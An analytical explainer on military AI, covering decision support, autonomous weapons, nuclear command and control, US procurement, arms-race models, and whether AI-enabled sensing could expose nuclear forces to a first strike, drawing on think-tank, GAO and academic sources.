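# Military AI, arms races between nuclear powers, and trust in private suppliers of defence AI

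## What are military AI, nuclear deterrence and defence procurement?

Military AI is software that learns from data or generates text or plans, and that armed forces use in weapons, intelligence, logistics or command. An early example is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s to work out how to move troops and supplies. But AI was far from a strategic priority for militaries until 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group. That year the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to its surveillance data, China published a national plan for AI, and Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design used in today's general-purpose models.

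Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Defence procurement is the process by which a military decides what it needs, pays a supplier to make it and tests whether it works. Both matter for military AI because nuclear-armed states buy much of their AI from private companies, and software meant for conventional war can change what a nuclear rival fears.

### Four uses of military AI

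A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions, but a person formally makes the decision. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and has the data company Palantir as its lead contractor, brings together satellite images, drone footage and other data and picks out possible targets. A commander then chooses whether to strike. Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish between systems that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next and those that prescribe a course of action. Users of all three are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, a map that shows an enemy column in red can steer an officer towards firing even though the software hasn't recommended it.

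An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, gives the example of a drone that identifies a military installation and fires on it without an operator confirming the target. If the same drone waited for that confirmation, it would be semi-autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the American definition depends on the operator's role and not on how advanced the technology is, so even a fairly crude weapon can count as autonomous. States have not agreed on an international definition.

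American policy allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review them before development and again before fielding to make sure that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rules allow a waiver for urgent military need. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

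A large language model is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, is offering commercial models to its three million civilian and military staff through a platform named GenAI.mil. A logistics officer might use one to summarise forty maintenance reports. The categories overlap, though. The makers of one successful entry in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest plan to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones (Toh and Ayoub).

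Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures with which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. US Air Force and Space Force officials quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* describe modest uses of AI in NC3, such as software that helps an order reach its destination quickly and securely, and they insist that a machine alone will never decide on nuclear use. That promise does not address what SIPRI researchers argue is the likelier danger, that people stay in the process but lose what they need to judge well, such as time and a clear account of where a warning came from.

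### Deterrence and what can upset it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. All nine continued to modernise their forces in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks threaten this capability directly because they target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. Suppose a state has 60 missiles and its rival can find and destroy 80 per cent of them. Twelve would survive, and an attack would look irrational. At 95 per cent, only three would survive, and the rival might hope to shoot them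 down. A state with 600 missiles would still have 30. Better detection therefore matters most to states with small arsenals, whether it comes from a nuclear programme or from ordinary reconnaissance software.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons. A state that doubts its second strike (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) has a reason to do either. It may also misread its rival's motives. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less safe and the other responds in kind. SIPRI's researchers think worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Washington sees the same build-up as a threat that calls for a response.

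Wars can also become nuclear without deliberate escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without foreseeing it, and accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Inadvertent escalation is more likely when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can carry either type of warhead. A cyberattack on such a satellite, planned with AI for purely conventional reasons, might look to the victim like the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

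### How a military buys a weapon

American officials usually speak of "acquisition", which the Congressional Research Service explains covers everything from design and testing to deployment and disposal. The Army's purchase of the Integrated Visual Augmentation System shows how these stages can fit together and how they can fail to. The system is a headset that lays digital information over a soldier's view of the battlefield and, in its latest prototypes, uses AI to pick out objects of interest.

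Defence procurement begins with a requirement, a statement of what the troops need to be able to do. For the headset, which the Army has been working on since 2018, the requirement was to give soldiers augmented reality in close combat. A department-wide bureaucracy used to process requirements for major systems, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it abolished in November 2025.

The next step is to award the contract. The prime contractor holds the main contract and manages the other suppliers. For the headset, this was Microsoft, under a 2021 award worth up to $22 billion.

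Testing should then show whether the design works. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines three kinds of testing. Contractors and government staff carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a design before initial production. The government alone runs operational testing, in which ordinary military users try the system under realistic conditions before the military commits to full production. They traditionally use items from a small first production run. Live-fire testing measures how lethal a weapon is and how well it survives.

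According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that programme officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the headset. They add that in 2023 a congressman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from using it.

Fielding is the last stage before years of maintenance, when the military hands the system to the units that will fight with it. The headset never reached this stage. Nearly 10,000 headsets from the first two versions are going into storage, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), and the Army plans to start again with a new prototype.

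Not every purchase follows this sequence. Since 2020 officials have been able to choose among several routes, including separate ones for urgent needs and for software. Hegseth wants the military to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, but a test result applies only to the version tested. Unless testing keeps the same pace, the military will often be using a model that has not been through an operational test.

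The type of contract determines who pays for cost overruns. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. This suits work that nobody can price in advance, but it gives the supplier little reason to economise. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier delivers for an agreed sum and absorbs any overrun. This protects the budget, but a firm that bid too low may cut corners or press for changes. Bonuses can also reward poor performance. GAO found that the government paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees to encourage punctual delivery of the F-35 fighter, on terms that let the contractor deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still collect part of the money.

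The US military buys much of its AI through other transaction agreements, a contract form exempt from many standard procurement rules that officials use to buy prototypes quickly. Congress created it in 1989 as a pilot scheme to bring in outsiders such as universities, but most of the money has gone to large established contractors, because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" supplier is loose enough for them to qualify. Microsoft's headset award took this form, and Hegseth has made it one of two default routes for buying software. The drawbacks, according to Toh and Ayoub, are that the supplier need not certify its cost data, the usual duties to hold a competition do not apply, and the supplier has more room to keep the rights to technology that the government paid it to develop.

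Weak rights to data and software lead to vendor lock-in, in which the government depends on one supplier because that supplier's data formats, software or knowledge make switching costly. The government can also exclude a supplier through a supply chain risk designation, which bars its products from specified government systems or contracts. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the Pentagon imposed this designation on the AI laboratory Anthropic in 2026, after the company sought to keep its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

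### The argument against relying on private AI

Critics of the Pentagon's AI programme tend to make one part or another of a larger argument. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Rivalry pushes states to field AI early, before they know how well it works.
2. Suppliers gain from overselling products that their buyers cannot inspect.
3. Past failures show that the buyers' own checks are weak.
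4. Between nuclear powers, one failure could be catastrophic.

The conclusion is that private AI is too dangerous for nuclear rivals to rely on.

Some of the best evidence of haste comes from Hegseth. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, he wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. He also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that success is now measured by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is somewhat overstated, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". Delay does harm too. According to GAO, major American weapon programmes are now expected to take more than 12 years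 to deliver a first capability, and soldiers make do with older equipment while they wait.

AI makes sellers' exaggerations harder to catch, because the supplier often owns the code and even its developers may struggle to explain a given output. When the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for dealing with Silicon Valley, asked vendors to fill in worksheets on responsible AI, some left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. Toh and Ayoub report that a 2022 review by the unit found the department "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Buyers can still sometimes learn about a system by examining it closely and complaining. In 2025 the Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and the drone maker Anduril was a "black box", because it could not tell whether unauthorised users had access to data. The Army has apparently since reduced the problem.

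The headset also only partly supports the claim that checks are weak. Officials signed an enormous contract without a basic measure of whether soldiers could tolerate wearing the headset. But soldiers did try it, and the Army did not use it in combat. GAO's auditors see a wider pattern in which testing mostly uncovers problems that began earlier, with optimistic promises about technology, cost and time. This suggests that the main weakness is in the decision to go ahead rather than in the testing. But testing is getting weaker too, because Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

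Software that mistakes a truck for a missile launcher could lead to nuclear war, but only if people believe it, act on it, and act in a way that the other side takes for an attack on its deterrent. Any of those steps may fail to happen. SIPRI researchers expect the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term. The risk can matter even if this chain of events is unlikely, because the loss would be so large, but there is no good estimate of how likely it is.

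Even if all four premises are true, the argument doesn't compare private suppliers with government developers. Haste, weak checks and nuclear stakes would make software written by government engineers risky too. Only the commercial motive to oversell is specific to private suppliers. Governments may also have no good substitute for these suppliers because, as the Belfer Center group observes, private firms hold the advantage at every stage from chip design to the training of advanced models.

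"Private-sector AI" also covers three kinds of supplier. Established weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and RTX are adding AI to their existing products. Newer defence technology firms, chiefly Palantir and Anduril, build data platforms and drones for military customers. General AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI make models for general use and later adapt them for the armed forces. A missile maker works to a military requirement from the start, whereas a laboratory supplies a largely finished model and changes it on its own timetable. The contracted supplier may also use another company's model. Anthropic's, for example, has reached the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems.

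## Are the nuclear powers in an AI arms race?

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith 2020) defines an arms race as a lasting rivalry between two hostile powers that leads each to acquire military capability in competition with the other. By that definition, the United States is in an arms race with both China and Russia. Other scholars reserve the term for unusually fast growth in military spending caused by the rivalry itself. By that standard, the case for an AI arms race is weaker. Planned American spending on drones and autonomy has grown very quickly, but in October 2026 the Pentagon was still asking Congress for much of the money, and there is far less public evidence about China and Russia.

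### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model follows two countries that hold x and y units of arms:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's stock grows. The term ky is its reaction to its rival's arms, and a larger k means a stronger reaction. The term −ax stands for what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a country has, the more their cost holds it back. The constant g is grievance, which would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival. The second equation describes the other country in the same way, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

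Building stops when both rates are zero. The countries settle at that point only if ab is greater than kl, which means roughly that restraint outweighs mutual fear. The first country then ends up with (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) units. For example, if a = b = 0.5, g = h = 1 and k = l = 0.3, then ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.09, so each country settles at 0.8/0.16 = 5 units. If k and l are 0.6 instead, kl is 0.36, which is greater than ab, and the build-up never ends. Each country adds 1.5 units a year when both have 5, and 2 a year when both have 10.

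Grievance affects how many arms the countries hold but not whether they race. Doubling g and h in the stable example doubles each stock to 10 units, where it stays. Restraint by one country can be enough to prevent a race. If k is 0.6 and l is 0.3, then kl is 0.18 and both countries stop adding arms, at about 16 and 11 units.

Smith points out that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even if every pair would be stable alone. The same numbers illustrate this. Suppose each country reacts at a rate of 0.3 to each of the other two. Any two alone would settle at 5 units. With all three, each country's combined reaction rate is 0.6, which exceeds its fatigue of 0.5, so all three build without limit. So studying the American rivalries with China and Russia separately isn't enough to conclude that both will remain stable.

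Delay can also upset a stable balance. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) assume that both countries respond after a delay, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time. With the stable numbers above, their formula gives a maximum delay of just under two years. If the delay is longer, the countries overshoot and swing around the balance instead of settling. Taken literally, this is an argument for faster procurement, contrary to the usual worry about haste, but the equations don't account for whether the weapons work.

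The countries in Richardson's model have no fixed budget and don't plan ahead. He wrote that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The equations also leave out the decision to go to war. Stability in the model means only that the build-up stops. This doesn't guarantee strategic stability, because two countries could level off with forces that tempt both to strike first. The model suits warships better than software, since a software update can improve a thousand drones without increasing their number.

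The evidence for the model is mixed. Richardson tested it on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially. But as Smith explains, spending can grow in the same way because of pressures inside each country, or because both are responding to a third country. Later statistical studies found little evidence that countries react to each other's spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

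### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors that choose how careful to be, whereas the countries in Richardson's model choose only how much to build. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

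A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But it also adds a risk of disaster of ε to the cases in which it would have won anyway. With n teams, those cases have a probability of 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

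The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1.

| Competitors | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More enmity and more competitors both raise the risk in this model, though extra competitors can lower it in one variant, where each team knows only its own capability. A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then counts for more and corner-cutting for less. Surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities also raises the risk, because a leader that can see a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay in front. This complicates arms control, which usually depends on each side knowing what the other has. But Armstrong and colleagues also note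 that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a later model that builds on this idea. In it, spending on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. As in the earlier model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

None of these percentages is a forecast for military AI. In the model, teams race once for an enormous prize and the winner can't withdraw its system, whereas armed forces field many systems over many years and can withdraw a bad one. An unreliable weapon is also worth little, so a general has more reason to care about safety than a team in the model does.

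Militaries do sometimes sacrifice safety for speed, though. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Its managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Militaries can rush in this way even without a foreign rival, so ending an arms race would not necessarily stop them.

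### What the three powers are buying

The American figures are the most detailed. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42 per cent more than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the request included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics" (supplying forces under attack). Counter-drone technology brings the total to about $75 billion. By comparison, the Brennan Center for Justice counts at least $75 billion for all the Pentagon's AI programmes since 2016, excluding secret ones.

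Funding for autonomy would rise about fourfold under the 2027 request, from $13.4 billion to nearly $54 billion, though the comparison is rough because the 2027 figure also covers logistics. The $13.4 billion comes from the 2026 request, the first to give autonomy its own section, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The nearly $54 billion is the proposed budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office in charge of drones, up from $225.9 million a year earlier. That much larger increase is misleading because the new figure combines spending on all uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Task & Purpose.

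Congress may not provide the money. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if this failed, it would have to consider how many "exquisite weapons and systems" to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In mid-October, Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). A surge in drones therefore need not mean a larger military, since some of them may replace ships and aircraft.

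China is clearly one reason for the American effort. The drone office took over Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threats behind its recommendations. The Pentagon is also bringing the military's drone operations together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

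In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026. The Pentagon planned to increase military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. Ferguson wants the United States to build far more, and the comparison makes that case look stronger than it is, because it sets the output of a whole Chinese industry against one American military programme. The Chinese figure indicates how many drones China could make in a long war, not how many its armed forces have. Ferguson also cites Chinese displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones. These displays take skill in software, but the drones are not being jammed or shot at.

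Purchases by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, are much harder to measure because the government does not publish how much of its defence budget goes to AI or drones. The announced total budget rose by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025.

Russia mass-produces drones for its war in Ukraine. But Ferguson considers it far behind in chips, data centres and advanced models, partly because about a million people, many of them technically skilled, left within months of the invasion. Ukraine hopes to make ten million drones in 2026, so Russia's most urgent competitor in drones is probably Ukraine rather than the United States.

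### The nuclear build-up

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the two main obstacles to extending the treaty were Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts that the US arsenal was large enough given China's build-up.

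SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States about 3,700 and China at least 600, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantling. China had been adding about 100 a year. At that pace it would need some three decades to match the American stockpile, so Perry World House's phrase "three nuclear peers" describes a trend more than the present balance. But at the same pace China could reach the old New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in less than ten years if it deployed its whole stockpile.

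All three countries are seeking to increase their deployed strategic arsenals and to field "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France also plans a larger arsenal.

The nuclear competition looks more like Richardson's model than the AI competition does, because the weapons can be counted and a treaty that used to limit the reaction is no longer in force. It also involves three countries, so if Washington builds to match Russia and China combined, Moscow and Beijing each have a reason to build in response. Fatigue may be weak too. The Senate committee supports more money for drones, missile defence and strategic forces, and points out that defence would still take only 3.22 per cent of American GDP, well below the Cold War average.

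AI enters this competition mainly through conventional forces. If the United States used AI to track submarines or improve its missile defences (see the next section), China could respond by building more warheads instead of developing its own AI. A small American AI programme could then cause a large Chinese nuclear build-up, which would not appear in a comparison of the two countries' AI budgets.

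### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. He uses a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under it, two or more countries must be increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition between them rather than domestic pressures. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25. Bloomberg Government found only about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the total.

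In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent, citing Bloomberg's work from a few years before. "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority," he said. He prefers the term "adoption competition". He argues that the United States and China will have roughly the same AI, and that the US military is at least five years behind the best AI, so a lead of six to twelve months for American laboratories hardly matters. In his view, the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use the technology well.

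Autonomy, drones and contested logistics make up about 3.6 per cent of the 2027 request, but this can't be compared directly with the earlier 1 per cent figure, because many drones contain little AI and much military AI isn't used in drones. The gap in access has narrowed since Scharre spoke, now that the whole department can use commercial models. Scharre's main point still holds, though, because giving staff officers chatbots doesn't mean an army has worked out how to fight with AI.

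A bigger problem with using the share as a test is that Wallace's definition concerns growth in total military spending, and a country could be racing hard while spending very little of its budget on AI. Software is also cheap compared with aircraft carriers, and private investors have funded most of the development of the models the Pentagon uses. A low share shows that AI isn't driving the defence budget, but AI could still be important and officials could still be impatient for it.

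Total spending does not yet clearly show two rivals racing in Wallace's sense. Whether the United States passes his test depends on Congress. An increase of 42 per cent would be far above the threshold. But Bloomberg Government's figure implies a 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion, and the $1.15 trillion that the Pentagon requested through ordinary appropriations is only about 9 per cent more, before adjusting for inflation. China's announced growth is also below 10 per cent, though outside analysts have long suspected that the official budget omits some military spending. Russia's spending has risen sharply, but mainly because it is fighting a war.

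Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that, for this reason, scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. Scharre adds that the largest advantages may come from civilian uses. Between 1830 and 1890, for example, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person while Russia's grew by 7 per cent, and the balance of military power shifted accordingly.

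This is a good objection to the phrase "AI arms race", but it doesn't rule out an arms race in military applications of AI. The internal combustion engine was also a general-purpose technology, and countries still raced to build tanks and bombers that used it. Hatz finds that scholars accept that an AI competition could include such a race.

Scharre himself worries about what he calls an arms race in speed. Each side automates more of its decisions because the other has, until people can no longer keep up, and neither side gains an advantage. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, highlights a question from Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, about what the United States should do if its rivals' machines make worse decisions but faster ones. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem when automated trading caused sudden crashes, and regulators introduced automatic pauses, but no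 regulator can impose pauses on two armies. A race in speed wouldn't necessarily show up in a budget, so one can agree with Scharre about spending and still think the competition is dangerous.

### Can belief in a race produce one?

Believing in an arms race can, in principle, start one. In Richardson's model, the reaction terms k and l depend partly on what each government thinks the other is doing. Suppose two countries are in the stable example, reacting at 0.3, and officials in both come to believe that the other is racing. If they start to react at 0.6, they are in a race that neither planned, and each country's purchases seem to confirm the other's belief. Belief can also affect safety. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works, warned that the "arms race" narrative itself creates significant new risks. Scharre's later article explains one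 of them, which is that governments may cut corners on testing if they think they are in a race.

Something like this has happened before. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered from these weapons, and according to Scharre neither side gained a significant military advantage.

Some people also benefit from the belief that there is an arms race. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says talk of an arms race is usually political rhetoric, often used to press for more spending. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, called for more investment in AI by saying that there might be an arms race but "we're not yet in it". Companies that sell military AI also gain from higher spending, so their warnings about China are weak evidence unless someone without a contract at stake can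 confirm them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but that the United States could provoke it into doing so. They note that many Americans already describe a race with China, and that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024. Their argument concerns the most advanced general models, not drones or targeting software, where China is plainly competing.

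Fear of falling behind is also spreading beyond the largest powers. Chatham House (2026) reports that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating worldwide, partly because more countries worry about depending on American or Chinese technology. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous.

Still, governments have reason to buy drones even if they don't believe they are in a race, because Ukraine has shown that drones work. The Pentagon official who presented the 2027 budget justified it by saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", and Chinese and Russian officers can see this too. If all three countries are mostly learning from Ukraine, their spending would rise together even if none of them was reacting to the others, and less talk of a race would do little to slow it. There is also a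 risk that a government will wrongly decide its rival isn't racing and discover the mistake too late to catch up.

The available figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know whether American plans would shrink if China's did, but neither country has tried cutting back. Reassurance, including the US–China talks covered in a later section, is one of the few ways to find out.

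The argument against relying on private AI depends more on what officials believe than on whether the spending meets a scholar's definition of an arms race. An official who expects a rival to pull ahead has a reason to skip a test even if the rival is making no progress. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth claims that moving too slowly is the greater risk, which is direct evidence of this attitude in Washington. The evidence from Beijing is more limited and mixed. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese officers he meets are sceptical about AI and want people to supervise it. But he also fears that the Chinese military may take more risks with unreliable systems because it feels behind, or because Xi Jinping has ordered it to field them.

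## Can AI expose nuclear forces to a first strike?

AI probably won't soon let any country destroy all of a major rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Mobile missiles and submarines are hard to find, and an attacker would have to hit nearly all of them within minutes of each other. The danger is greater for countries with small arsenals. A government may also react dangerously if it wrongly believes that a rival has found its weapons.

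Specialists disagree about how close the threat is. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI combined with other technologies can already track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduces studies suggesting that America's prospects of protecting itself by destroying a major rival's nuclear forces are "poor and declining".

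Bracken's main illustration is a car insurer's phone app, which can record how fast customers drive and where they go, and even work out who is driving. But those customers chose to install the app, whereas missile crews try to hide. Bracken also mentions hacked phones. One careless soldier's phone could reveal the location of a launcher, but not of all the launchers.

### Finding and hitting mobile missiles

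A mobile launcher is a large vehicle that carries a missile and survives by moving. An attacker has to detect, recognise, track and hit it before it gets away. AI could help at each stage. Software could compare satellite pictures of a missile base to detect that a vehicle has left. It could then point radar satellites at the nearby roads, match their images with intercepted radio signals and estimate where the launcher is going. Human analysts can do this for one base, but not for a whole country in a few minutes.

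Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide only about 30 per cent of the time over land, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Using hourly weather records, they found that satellites could have photographed four American submarine and bomber bases at the same time during less than 1 per cent of 2021.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they used to be too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and would cover a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the 2007 design, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands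 of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

Recognising a launcher may be harder than photographing it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile carrier that looked exactly like an articulated lorry. Suppose a country hides 100 such launchers among 200,000 lorries, and software recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lorries. It would flag 99 launchers and about 2,000 lorries, so only about one alert in 21 would be correct. Tracking vehicles over time would improve those odds, because it could show which ones had come from missile bases. Radio signals could also mislead, because a country could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

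Training data are also scarce. Nobody has pictures of a nuclear power hiding its launchers in a nuclear crisis, and countries needn't reveal their best decoys in peacetime exercises. A US Air Force test showed how much such gaps can matter. Experimental software trained to recognise a missile from an oblique angle was tested on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. The test dates from 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved since, but better software can't supply the missing pictures. An attacker might not discover a gap in the training data until the attack had begun.

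Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the launcher can move before a missile arrives. A long-range ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to reach its target. AI can't reduce that time, though it can shorten the delay between a sighting and an order to fire. In 30 minutes, a launcher travelling at 60 km/h could reach any point on a 60 km stretch of road. If a nuclear warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, the attacker needs ten warheads to cover that stretch. If the launcher can go 15 km in any direction across country, the attacker needs at least 25. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one with more freedom. At 25 warheads each, 100 launchers would require 2,500, far more than the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy.

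A conventional missile has to land much closer to a launcher than a nuclear missile does, so it needs fresh information in flight or onboard software that can recognise the launcher. The United States has kept its nuclear missiles from receiving information after launch because an enemy might interfere with the transmission. Drones could avoid part of the problem by waiting near the target. Michael Horowitz, the director of Perry World House, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker would still have to track launchers across a large country and pass their positions to its weapons, all at the same time.

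Conventional attacks on nuclear forces have already happened, though. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Because these were fixed sites, the attacks don't show that drones can hunt mobile missiles, but they do show that a country without nuclear weapons may be willing to hit a nuclear power's strategic forces. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the air attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

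### Searching for submarines

Ballistic missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find once they leave port. Navies search for them mainly with passive sonar, which detects the sound of their machinery and propellers. AI could pick out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of waves and shipping, combine readings from many sensors and suggest where to search next.

Any software that listens for submarines faces a trade-off, described in *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. Software that is too sensitive overwhelms its users with false alarms, while software that isn't sensitive enough misses the submarine. Better software improves the trade-off, but submarines have been getting quieter faster than sonar has improved. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine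 collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other. Warmer seas may also help submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that climate change is reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it examines.

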